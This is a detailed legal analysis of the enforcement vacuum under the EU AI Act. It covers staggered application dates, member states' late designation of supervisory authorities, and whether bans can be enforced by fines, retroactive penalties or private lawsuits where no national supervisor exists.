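# When AI duties apply before regulators exist: enforcement gaps in law and in practice

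## How an AI duty becomes enforceable

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes bind companies before any public body can enforce them. This period, called an enforcement vacuum, can arise because nobody has named an authority, because the authority has no legal powers, or because it has too few people to use them. The main example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets rules for providers (companies that develop AI systems or models and put them on the market) and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages until August 2028. Much of the supervision falls to authorities that the 27 member states had to choose by 2 August 2025, and most governments were late.

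The enforcement gap has a lot to do with the AI Act being an EU regulation rather than a directive. A directive sets a result that each member state must write into national law, so companies usually have no new duty until the national parliament acts. A regulation binds companies without that step. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, ends with the standard wording that it is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". But the AI Act leaves each state to choose its own authorities and write its own penalty rules, much as a directive would, so a slow government can delay enforcement even though the duties already apply.

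### From a duty to a fine

The Act bans AI systems that detect employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety reasons, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Suppose an employer uses software that scores how engaged its employees look on video calls. Seven things must be in place before that employer pays a fine: the duty, the date it starts to apply, a named authority, legal powers, staff with the right expertise, a procedure and a penalty.

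Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains the ban, and Article 113 makes it apply from 2 February 2025. The employee then needs somebody to complain to. The European Commission's *Article 70* requires each state to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems. The Act calls both types of body national competent authorities. One market surveillance authority also acts as its country's single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states.

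A named authority still needs powers to demand the software's documentation, inspect the premises and open an investigation. An older EU regulation on product safety checks lists such powers, but national law has to give them to a particular body. In a letter of 25 June 2025 to the member states, *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Commission asked which authorities they had chosen and, separately, which provisions of national law empowered them. It also asked when they expected to adopt the legal act if it was not ready by the deadline, which suggests that five weeks before the deadline the Commission expected some governments to miss it.

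Someone at the authority then has to determine whether the software infers emotions or only detects a face. Article 70 therefore requires enough permanent staff with in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, among other fields. Zenner (2024) counted 55 categories of national enforcement activity in *The AI Act*, a list of everything the law requires of member states.

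The last two links, procedure and penalty, are legal again. The authority must follow due process and allow the employer to go to court, and in some countries a court imposes the fine instead of the authority. Article 99 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*) caps fines for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. It also requires member states to set their own penalty rules and notify the Commission of them.

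If any link in the chain is missing, the employer is safe from a fine. Without investigators, no one brings a case under the penalty rules, and a court is likely to overturn a fine imposed without the required procedure. Some links matter more than others, though. An authority with powers but no penalty rules could still usefully order the employer to stop, even though it could not back the order with a fine.

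### Three degrees of vacuum

In practice, enforcement tends to fail where governments have to name a regulator, give it powers or staff it. The duty's status differs considerably depending on which of these steps is missing.

Where a state has named no authority, a complaint has no addressee, and the Commission and other states have nobody to call.

If a state has named an authority but not yet passed the law that gives it powers, the authority can answer questions and publish advice, but it cannot compel a company to hand over a file. This situation can last, as it did in Germany. Zenner wrote in August 2024 that Germany had decided on the Bundesnetzagentur, its federal network regulator, as market surveillance authority. The agency's page *Single point of contact* later listed the tasks it would have unless the new federal government or the legislature decided otherwise. *The AI Act Implementation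 Timeline*, a summer 2026 review by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports that the Commission's list included contact points for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain that were subject to a final national decision.

An authority that has its powers but lacks the staff or money to use them is the hardest case to see from outside, because the shortage isn't published in any official journal. Every two years each state must report to the Commission on its authorities' finances and staff and assess whether they are adequate, so the government that sets the budget also judges whether it is enough. The Commission regards the matter as open. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its announcement that enforcement had begun, says that effective enforcement will also depend on states properly designating and resourcing their authorities. The Commission's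 own AI Office, which supervises AI models and some systems, has a similar weakness. Under the AI Omnibus it is to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure".

### The AI Act's duties and their supervisors

The Act sorts most of its duties by the risk an AI system poses. The strictest prohibit practices such as social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images and the emotion detection in the example above. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine such bans. The AI Omnibus added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

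High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet certain conditions. Some count as high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets credit. Annex III of the Act lists these uses. Others are safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices or toys, and Annex I lists the relevant laws. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of their data and make human oversight possible, among other things. The transparency duties in Article 50 are lighter. A chatbot must tell people that they are dealing with a machine, deepfakes need a label, and generated content needs a machine-readable mark. Providers and deployers also have a modest duty, softened by the AI Omnibus, to support AI literacy among their staff.

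EU law has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many different products. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models may pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that could come from help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, or cyberattacks. A general-purpose model with systemic risk is the closest equivalent in EU law to what researchers call a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given time.

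The Commission, acting through the AI Office, is the only supervisor of AI models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems by default. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model and reports that researchers still see national enforcement as dominant. The AI Omnibus then moved more supervision to the EU level. It gave the AI Office exclusive competence over systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider or corporate group, and over systems that form part of very large platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. National authorities still supervise several kinds of same-provider system, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure and those provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. The European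 Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions.

For example, if a company trains a model and sells a chatbot that runs on it, the AI Office supervises both. If a start-up then builds a recruitment tool on the same model, the AI Office still supervises the model, but the start-up and any employer who uses the tool answer to a national authority. If the country has no such authority, no one supervises the start-up or the employer.

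A missing notifying authority instead harms companies that are trying to comply. This authority approves private certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies once approved. Without it, a provider whose product needs outside certification may find nobody entitled to give it. As a stopgap, the AI Omnibus lets certifiers approved under existing product laws assess high-risk AI, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

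### The calendar

The dates below come from Articles 111 and 113, as amended by the AI Omnibus and reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The fines are maximums: the higher of the two figures applies to large companies and, under Article 99, the lower one applies to small and medium-sized firms.

| Date | Duty | Penalty | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
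| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; AI literacy | Prohibitions: €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, under an article that applied only from August 2025. Literacy: mainly national rules | National authorities; AI Office for systems in its remit |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models new to the market, with extra duties for systemic risk | €15 million or 3%, but only from August 2026 | Commission, through the AI Office |
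| 2 August 2026 | Transparency for chatbots, deepfakes and generated content | €15 million or 3% | National authorities; AI Office for systems in its remit |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for generators on the market before August 2026 | Ban: €35 million or 7%. Marks: €15 million or 3% | National authorities; AI Office for systems in its remit |
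| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% | Commission, through the AI Office |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses in Annex III | €15 million or 3% | National authorities; AI Office for systems in its remit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in products under Annex I | €15 million or 3% | National authorities, as a rule |

### Planned and unplanned gaps

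The legislator wrote some of the gaps into this calendar. The prohibitions applied from February 2025, but the chapters on governance and penalties, and the deadline for naming authorities, came six months later. The real gap was probably longer, because Article 113 left Chapter IX, which holds the rules on market surveillance, complaints and enforcement, at the general date of 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* accordingly puts the start of enforcement, prohibitions included, at that date. On this reading, the bans bound companies for eighteen months before the Act's own enforcement rules applied. It is unclear whether a well-prepared state could have fined anyone in late 2025, but Article 99 already applied by then, so a national law might have supplied the remaining rules.

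The gap is clearer for general-purpose models. Duties for new models began in August 2025, but Article 113 delayed the Commission's power to fine their providers under Article 101 for another year. The Commission's powers to investigate those providers, set out in Chapter IX, also took effect later. In the meantime, the AI Office could make requests and give advice. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, describes a year of implementation support and technical compliance dialogues. Article 101 also requires the Commission to adopt separate implementing acts with detailed arrangements and safeguards for fining proceedings (European Commission, *Article 101*).

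The rows for August 2027 and later show no enforcement vacuum, because those duties do not bind yet. Cooley, another law firm, reports that the AI Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 16 months under Annex III and 12 months under Annex I, in part because national authorities were late. Postponement closes the vacuum by removing the duty for now, so it does not help a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when its duties begin to apply is permanently exempt unless its design changes significantly, and so are further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

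Governments caused the other gap, which was unplanned. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that a week before the August 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule, and many had not announced their choice of authority or had not put it into law. By March 2026, Marcelin reports, the Commission's list held eight contact points out of 27. In the first year, the delay probably reduced enforcement less than one would expect from these numbers, because Chapter IX did not apply yet and even an authority designated on time would have had few powers under the Act. But the late states lost a year in which they could have hired and trained people.

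The transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026, were the first to start with the Act's penalty and surveillance rules already in force. The ban on sexual deepfake generators followed on 2 December 2026, with the same rules in place. If one of these duties has no working national supervisor today, it is because a government has yet to name the authority, empower it or staff it, and no longer because of a gap planned in the Act's timetable.

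## Which EU countries have named their AI supervisors

Under Article 70 of the AI Act, governments had to designate their market surveillance and notifying authorities by 2 August 2025. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a public guide to the Act, these authorities must work independently and impartially and have adequate money, staff, technical resources and infrastructure.

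Governments did much better with an earlier deadline. By 2 November 2024 they had to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data protection authorities. These bodies may request documents about the high-risk systems in Annex III. All 27 states have now listed theirs, and the law firm CMS counts 208 in its article *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. This was probably easier because the bodies already existed, so governments could list them without passing a law or opening an office.

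### Counting the authorities

A week before the August 2025 deadline, 21 states had not yet submitted an implementing law and 13 had not announced their choice of authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. Some of the 14 structures that were public by then came from weak sources. Bulgaria's came from a minor party in parliament, and Germany's from an unofficial copy of a draft that predated the 2025 federal election.

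Seven countries were on the Commission's list of single points of contact in September 2025: Cyprus, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain (Kroet, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*). By March 2026, only Italy had been added, and three of the eight entries were still provisional.

In April 2026 the research firm Cullen International surveyed 19 countries and found that only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law in place, while another nine had proposals (*Only a few EU countries have designated competent authorities*). The Future of Life Institute tracks all 27 member states. On 17 June 2026 it counted nine that had designated both types of authority, twelve with partial clarity (a bill, an announcement or one authority out of two) and six with no authority.

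Germany and Poland, both in the partial group in June, have since brought their laws into force. If those laws also name a notifying authority, as the drafts did, the total rises from nine to at least eleven of the 27 member states, more than a year after the deadline.

On 1 September 2026, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) listed 72 bodies with a role under the Act, 41 of them market surveillance authorities and 28 notifying authorities. These numbers are much larger than earlier counts, but the survey counts bodies instead of states and includes Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

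### Why the counts disagree

The table below compares the Institute's June 2026 count with the Commission's list from that spring. An asterisk marks countries whose choice the Commission described as pending.

| Status in June 2026 | On the Commission's list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Slovenia* | Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Malta |
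| Partial | Latvia, Luxembourg*, Spain* | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |
| No authority | None | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Only five countries pass both tests. One reason is that a state can have a contact point without full designation, since a contact point is a single body and full designation takes at least two roles. Another is delay at the European Commission. Its *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that the Commission considers states' notifications of their authorities before it publishes anything. Slovenia's law took effect in November 2025, but the list still showed the country's choice as pending months later.

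Latvia's entry on the list has no asterisk, but the Future of Life Institute knows only of a ministry report that suggests 12 to 14 market surveillance authorities and recommends a notifying authority. Spain set up a dedicated AI agency in 2023, well before the deadline, but still counts as partial because its notifying authority exists only in a draft law.

Cabas Arráiz treats late states more leniently, listing only two of the 30 countries, Bulgaria and Iceland, as undefined. The database lists Austria and Belgium with the regulators expected to get the job, although neither country had appointed anyone by June. Sixty of the 72 entries are based on a primary source such as a law or a decree. The database helps show which regulator a company will probably deal with, but it is a poor guide to which regulators can act today.

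CMS gives the largest figure, saying that the member states complied with Article 70 and that the EU now has around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities. These are mostly the bodies that already police 38 categories of product, from toys and lifts to fertilisers. They include the Greek recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira.

CMS's position has a basis in law, because the Act generally makes the existing authority for a product responsible for the AI inside it. But the AI duties for those products start only in August 2028. A recycling agency also has no authority over an employer who scores employees' emotions, or over an unlabelled deepfake. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* leaves such bodies out unless a national law or draft expressly names them, which seems the better way to measure compliance with Article 70. CMS itself worries mainly that 2,000 authorities will interpret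 the same law differently.

### Denmark and Ireland: early starters

Denmark's Law No. 467 took effect on the day of the deadline. It made the Agency for Digital Government the notifying authority, the coordinating market surveillance authority and the contact point, and gave the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration surveillance roles. Cullen International and the Future of Life Institute both count Denmark as ready.

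A year later, when the transparency duties began, Denmark had no supervisor for them. The digital affairs ministry was still choosing the authorities, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a newspaper report of 6 August. The previous government's bill to settle the matter had lapsed because of the general election in March 2026, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it as early as possible in the next parliamentary year. Evidently the 2025 law did not extend to the transparency duties. Denmark had authorities for some parts of the Act and none for others, which a table with one entry per country cannot show.

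Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who discovers an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said that companies cannot put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and should be able to expect an authority that can advise them.

Ireland's enterprise minister issued regulations designating the country's AI authorities on 25 July 2025, eight days before the deadline, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update*. The regulations name 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, including the Central Bank, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, the Data Protection Commission and the Health and Safety Authority. Two ministers, the medicines regulator and the communications regulator act as notifying authorities. In September the government said Ireland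 was one of the few member states fully ready to enforce the rules, Kroet reported.

That was probably too optimistic. Somebody has to decide which of the 15 bodies handles a complaint about, for example, a chatbot that a bank uses to screen job applicants. The minister is the contact point for now, and the government planned to hand coordination to a new National AI Office by 2 August 2026. Ireland was in Cullen International's April survey but was not one of the three countries with a national AI law. A minister designated the 15 bodies by regulation, so it is unclear whether they had penalty rules to apply at that point.

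### Germany and Poland: late starters

Germany had chosen the Bundesnetzagentur by August 2024, but took almost two more years to turn the choice into law. The cabinet adopted a draft on 10 February 2026, and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, scheduled its debate and vote for 11 June (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The upper house cleared the law in July. It came into force on 29 July 2026 (Techkoll, 2026, *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll*), almost a year after the deadline and four days before the transparency duties applied.

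The law designates the competent authorities and sets fines for infringements. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced on the day the law took effect that it was taking up its central role immediately. So in August 2026 people in Germany had an authority to contact about an unlabelled deepfake, while people in Denmark did not, even though Denmark had legislated a year earlier.

Poland decided to create a new regulator, the Commission on Development and Safety of AI. The lower house, the Sejm, passed the law on 11 June 2026, and most of it took effect on 11 August. The parts on inspections, complaints and penalties followed only in late October, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026), to give the ministry time to set up the Commission. The transparency duties therefore applied for about twelve weeks before anyone in Poland could enforce them under the new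 law.

Łozińska (2026) reports in *Kto pokieruje komisją ds. sztucznej inteligencji?* that the Sejm had to change its rules of procedure on 4 September to let the speaker or a group of 35 members nominate the regulator's chair. The candidate, Pamela Krzypkowska, had a public hearing in the Senate on 15 September, and the Sejm appointed her three days later for a five-year term.

At the hearing, civil society groups asked Krzypkowska about the regulator's independence, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). They had some reason to ask, because she had run a department at the digital ministry, which also provides the commission's administrative support. The law says, however, that the commission's staff act independently when carrying out its tasks.

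She promised that the first inspections would cover apps that "undress" people in photos and systems that assess emotions at work, so employers with engagement-scoring software should be among the first to hear from the Polish regulator. Complaints were arriving by the end of September, a month before there was a procedure for them, according to the headline of Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026). By early November, the website of the regulator, the Komisja Rozwoju i Bezpieczeństwa Sztucznej Inteligencji, had news of its first meeting and a page for complaints.

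### What held governments up

Elections are the best-documented cause of delay. The Danish bill lapsed because of one, and in Germany the draft from before the 2025 election never became law, so the next government had to introduce its own. This risk depends on the legal instrument a country uses. Ireland used ministerial regulations and Hungary a government decree, neither of which can lapse the way a bill can. But an authority set up this way may be weaker, since in many countries only parliament can create new fines. Hungary's decree also makes a minister the market surveillance authority, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement of independence when the AI system under investigation belongs to the government.

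There is only weak evidence for the common explanation that delay depends on whether a country chooses one authority or many. Cabas Arráiz classes two thirds of the 30 countries as federated, with the work spread across existing sectoral bodies, and about a quarter as centralised. Both groups contain early and late states. Ireland, with 15 bodies, was on time, and Finland's decentralised law took effect in January 2026, but France and the Netherlands, which also want to use many bodies, still had only drafts in June. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications and was on the Commission's list by September 2025. Germany also concentrated the work in one agency but took until July 2026.

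Creating a new institution seems to cause delay. In Poland, nearly three months passed after the law took effect before a complaints page was open. This may be why most governments chose existing bodies. Cullen International names nine countries that have given, or plan to give, enforcement powers to their telecoms regulators, including Belgium, Sweden and Romania.

Rivalry between ministries is plausible but hard to document, partly because, as *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* notes, some of their discussions were confidential. The Dutch draft of April 2026 could reflect such rivalry, since it involves ten sectoral authorities and splits the coordinating role between the Data Protection Authority and the State Inspectorate for Digital Infrastructure. But the two had already published joint recommendations on how to supervise AI, so the split may instead reflect a good working relationship. In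 Romania, an early bill drew mostly negative opinions, partly for the more basic reason that its drafters had not taken the AI Act into account.

Some governments may also have waited for the AI Omnibus, because it reduced national authorities' work and postponed much of the rest. But it cannot explain why states missed the deadline, since the Commission proposed it only in November 2025, as Marcelin notes. At most, governments were reacting to earlier talk of a delay, which also came late. Kroet reports that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for a pause in the rules in September 2025, on the same day that the Commission opened a consultation on simplifying EU digital law.

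The Omnibus better explains the slow months that followed. Late designations had helped cause the postponement, which then gave the late governments less reason to hurry. But the bans and most of the transparency duties kept their dates, so governments that waited left those rules without a supervisor.

Governments faced little immediate risk from delay. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a state that names no authority, but such cases take a long time.

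### Staff and money

Less is known about budgets than about the other causes. The lists and tables above record names and legal bases, but not how many people work on AI at any national authority or how much money they have. Article 70 required states to send the Commission their first reports on these resources by 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for designating authorities, so a government with no authority would have had little to report.

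The available evidence is indirect. When the German law passed the upper house, the TÜV-Verband, which represents testing and certification companies, welcomed the concentration of surveillance in one agency and called for a rapid build-up of capable surveillance and notification processes, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026). Its members have a commercial interest in this, because they cannot certify high-risk AI until there is a working notifying authority. Still, the association probably would not have asked for a build-up if the capacity already existed.

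Countries that rely on existing bodies are giving AI supervision to authorities that already have other work, such as telecoms regulators and workplace inspectorates. Each of Ireland's 15 authorities needs access to someone who understands machine learning. The Act lets market surveillance authorities demand a high-risk system's source code under certain conditions, but CMS doubts that most of them could interpret it. Sharing experts between authorities would help, and countries with a strong coordinating body are probably better placed to do that.

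Poland's law makes a staff shortage at its new AI commission unusually risky. A company can ask the commission whether its reading of the AI Act is correct, including for a product it has not yet launched. The commission has 30 days to answer, or 60 in especially complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's reading stands and binds the commission, as the lawyer Gabriela Bar explained to Rzeczpospolita. Bar considers this possibly one of the most practical instruments in the law, and it may be for companies. But if the commission has too few lawyers to keep up with the requests, it will be bound by interpretations that nobody there has checked.

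## What the law says when a duty has no supervisor

Suppose again that an employer uses software to score how engaged employees look on video calls. It is a private company in a country that has named no AI authority and passed no penalty rules, and the vendor built the software on another company's model, so the AI Office has no role. The employer is then fairly safe from a fine under the AI Act, but it still faces some legal risk, mostly from civil courts and from regulators that enforce other laws.

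### Does the duty bind?

The ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act is directly applicable because it is part of a regulation, and nothing in the article makes it depend on a supervisor. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban covers placing a banned system on the market, putting it into service and using it, so it binds the vendor as well as the employer.

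Direct applicability has a limit, which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied in *Azienda Agricola Monte Arcosu Srl v Regione Autonoma della Sardegna* (2001). A company that had bought farmland in Sardinia wanted to join a regional register of people who farm as their main occupation, which would give it easier access to EU farm aid. An EU regulation required each state to define "main occupation" for companies, but Italy had not done so. The company asked an Italian court to apply the regulation anyway. The Court of Justice ruled that the Italian court could not, because although most provisions of a regulation take effect without national measures, some need them. Individuals cannot derive rights from a provision that leaves the state a choice it has not yet made.

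The ban in Article 5 of the AI Act leaves states no choice about what employers may do, but Article 70 lets them choose the authority and Article 99 lets them write the penalty rules. A judge can therefore apply the ban to an employer, but cannot treat the telecoms regulator as the AI authority just because it is the obvious candidate. France planned its legislation along these lines. It did not intend to adapt its existing laws to the Act, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, but it did draft a law giving authorities the power to enforce the Act.

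The scope of the ban is less certain. Recital 18 of the Act gives happiness, anger and satisfaction as examples of emotions, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Engagement could fall on either side. The ban probably covers software that infers boredom from a face, but not software that only checks whether someone is looking at the screen. The European Commission's guidelines are meant to help with such cases, but they are non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In a country without an authority, a civil judge may well be the first official to decide whether an engagement score is legal.

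### Can anyone impose a fine?

A country with no supervisor for a duty almost certainly cannot fine a company for breaching it, although parts of Article 99 of the EU AI Act look like a complete fining rule. Under paragraph 3, a breach of Article 5, which prohibits certain AI practices, "shall be subject to administrative fines" up to a fixed ceiling. Paragraph 7 lists ten factors for deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be, including how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company reported it. The AI Omnibus extended the lower ceilings for small and medium-sized firms to "small mid-caps", the next size up, but not for prohibited practices.

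But paragraph 1 leaves the penalty rules to the member states, and several other paragraphs depend on those rules being in place. National law determines who imposes the fine, some of the procedural safeguards, and the extent to which public bodies can be fined. If the employer were a ministry, a fine might therefore be impossible even in a country with a working authority.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives every data protection authority the power to fine, whereas Article 99 of the AI Act doesn't give that power to any national body. Even under the GDPR, Slovenia's authority could not fine anyone for years because national legislation was missing.

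Article 99 can arguably be read to allow fines in a country that has no penalty rules specific to AI, if an authority there has a general power to fine. The regulation itself sets the ceilings, the words "shall be subject to" are mandatory, and a state shouldn't be able to protect its companies by missing its deadline. The argument fails in the employer's country because nobody there can issue the decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the bans are enforceable from 2 August 2025 by "the designated authorities", so this reading also presupposes that a state has designated one.

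The case law is clearer on criminal penalties. In 2000 the watchmaker Rolex asked an Austrian court to open an investigation after customs officers found 19 fake watches, which had reportedly come from Italy and were bound for Poland (the Court of Justice's *Pressemitteilung N° 03/04* (2004)). An EU regulation prohibited such shipments and required states to introduce penalties, but it was unclear whether Austrian criminal law covered goods merely in transit. In *Criminal proceedings against X* (2004), the Court of Justice confirmed that states had to penalise the transit of counterfeits, but held that a national court cannot use the regulation to create or increase criminal liability. If no national rule prohibits the conduct, there can be no criminal penalty, "even if the national rule is contrary to Community law".

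When a duty has no supervisor, the government is the one in breach. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) gives 2 August 2025 as the deadline for states both to name authorities and to lay down penalty rules. The duty to penalise breaches of EU law is much older. *Commission v Greece*, a 1989 judgment, concerned Yugoslav maize that entered the EU as Greek, so nobody paid the import levy. The Court held that states must penalise breaches of EU law under conditions similar to those for comparable breaches of national law, and that the penalty must in any event be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", words that Article 99 of the AI Act repeats.

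A government's failure to meet this duty does not produce a fine for the employer, but it may still matter where national law already penalises similar conduct. The 1989 judgment requires authorities to pursue breaches of EU law as diligently as breaches of national law. If the country's labour code already penalises intrusive monitoring of staff, inspectors can't set the case aside just because the monitoring involves AI and another authority will be responsible for AI in future.

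### Can a later authority punish earlier conduct?

Suppose the country passes its law in 2027, and the new authority discovers that the employer has been using the software since March 2025. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights largely determines whether the authority can fine the employer for the early months. Under that article, nobody can be convicted for an act that was not a criminal offence when they committed it, or given a heavier penalty than applied at the time.

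Article 49 probably covers the fines in Article 99, although a government might argue that it doesn't because they are labelled administrative. The Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty as well as the label, and a fine of up to 7% of turnover is plainly meant to punish and deter.

A government that wants to fine past conduct has a better argument. The conduct was illegal from February 2025 under a published rule, and the maximum fines had been public since July 2024, so the employer could foresee both. On this view, Article 49 protects people from being surprised by the law but gives them no right to rely on the absence of an inspector. New rules about who decides a case and how also normally apply to earlier facts. Article 99 sets only a maximum fine, but this does not defeat the argument, because the EU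 courts have accepted wide discretion below a ceiling of 10% of turnover in EU competition law.

The argument from legality is that a ban without a penalty is not yet an offence. The regulation on counterfeit goods also contained a prohibition and told states to penalise it, and the Court still refused to let a national court supply the missing penalty. Article 99 is more detailed, since it sets ceilings and criteria. But until the state sets its penalties, the employer cannot know whether a breach will lead to a fine, a warning or some other measure, and no court or authority has the power to impose any of them.

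For conduct that predates the national law, the argument from legality seems stronger, mainly because of the counterfeit case. But no court has settled the point for the AI Act, and the answer depends on when the conduct took place.

| Date of the conduct | Rules in force | Can a later authority fine it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February to 1 August 2025 | The ban alone | Almost certainly not |
| From 2 August 2025 until national penalty rules apply | The ban and Article 99 | Doubtful |
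| After national penalty rules apply, but before the authority is working | The ban, Article 99 and national rules | Yes, within the limitation period |

An understaffed authority protects an employer much less than a missing law does. If the penalty rules exist, the authority can later hire investigators and go back to old cases, unless the limitation period has run out.

If the employer continues the infringement by using the software after the penalty rules take effect, that later use is new conduct, and a fine for it is not retroactive. Article 99 makes duration a factor in setting fines, which raises the harder question of whether the earlier months of use can increase the fine.

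The closest precedent is a criminal case, *Rohlena v. the Czech Republic*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2015. Czech courts had convicted a man of domestic abuse as one continuing offence, including acts he committed before the criminal code made domestic abuse a specific offence. The Court found no violation, partly because other provisions had already made the earlier acts punishable. The employer's earlier conduct may not have been punishable under any provision, so a cautious authority would count the length of the infringement only from the date the national penalty rules took effect. An employer who switches the software off the day before that date may then pay no penalty for two years of illegal use.

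Article 49 matters much less for orders. An order to stop using the software applies only to future use and does not punish anyone, so a new authority could issue one as soon as it had the powers, however long ago the employer installed the software.

### Can an employee or a competitor sue?

The best authority for private suits is a case brought by Muñoz, a Spanish company that grew a grape variety called Superior Seedless. Two British importers sold the same variety under other names, although EU regulations required correct labels. Muñoz complained several times to the British inspectorate responsible for checking fruit and vegetables, which took no action. Muñoz sued the importers in 1998. The High Court in London found that they had broken the EU rules, but held that the rules gave a grower no right to bring a civil action.

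On appeal, the question went to the Court of Justice, which held in *Muñoz* (Case C-253/00, 2002) that a trader must be able to enforce the labelling duty against a competitor in civil proceedings. The court reasoned that regulations, by their nature, confer rights that national courts must protect, and that private suits make the rules more effective by supplementing the work of the authorities. The inspectorate in this case had the necessary powers. If a private suit is available when a regulator chooses not to act, it is hard to see why it should be unavailable when there is no regulator.

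The grape ruling extends easily to competitors in the AI market. A software company that dropped emotion scoring to comply, and then lost customers to the vendor, is in much the same position as Muñoz. The Court of Justice relied on the fact that the quality standards were meant to promote fair trading. The AI Act likewise sets common rules for a single market, and a company that ignores them saves money at its rivals' expense.

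An employee is not a trader, so the ruling doesn't cover her directly. But the bans exist to protect people like her. The European Commission's guidelines connect the bans to human dignity, privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. In *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, the law firm Paul, Weiss advised clients that affected parties could enforce the bans in national courts before any regulator had powers, for example by seeking an injunction. It added that the Act contains no express right to damages.

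An employer's lawyer would answer that the legislator built a detailed system of public supervision and left out private claims, whereas the GDPR expressly provides for them. This is reasonable, but *Muñoz* weakens it considerably because the fruit regulations in that case also relied on public checks and had no provision for civil suits.

The right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter supports the same conclusion. It gives everyone whose rights under EU law have been violated a remedy before a court. If a national court accepted that the ban gives the employee a right, it could not then dismiss her case on the ground that she should have gone to an authority that doesn't exist. However, Article 47 does not specify which remedy she must get, and national law decides most practical questions, such as costs, time limits and access to evidence.

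Article 85 of the Act is of less use to the employee. It lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work, but in her country she has nobody to send the complaint to. Danish citizens were in this position over unlabelled deepfakes in August 2026. Even where an authority exists, Article 85 gives her no right to take it to court for failing to handle her complaint, as the GDPR does with data protection authorities. But Article 85 leaves other remedies untouched, so she does not have to wait for an authority before going to court.

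The practical obstacles are larger than the legal ones. An employee who sues her employer has to prove what the software does, and she probably can't get its documentation, which an authority could demand. Proof was easier for Muñoz because an expert could identify the grape. The employee also depends on the company she is suing for her wages, and she may have to pay its costs if she loses.

She can more easily use the ban as a defence. If the employer disciplines or dismisses her because of a low engagement score, she can argue before an employment tribunal that the score came from an illegal system, and the employer has to justify its decision anyway. The GDPR is the safer basis for claiming compensation because it gives people an express right to damages for unlawful use of their data, including for non-material harm such as distress.

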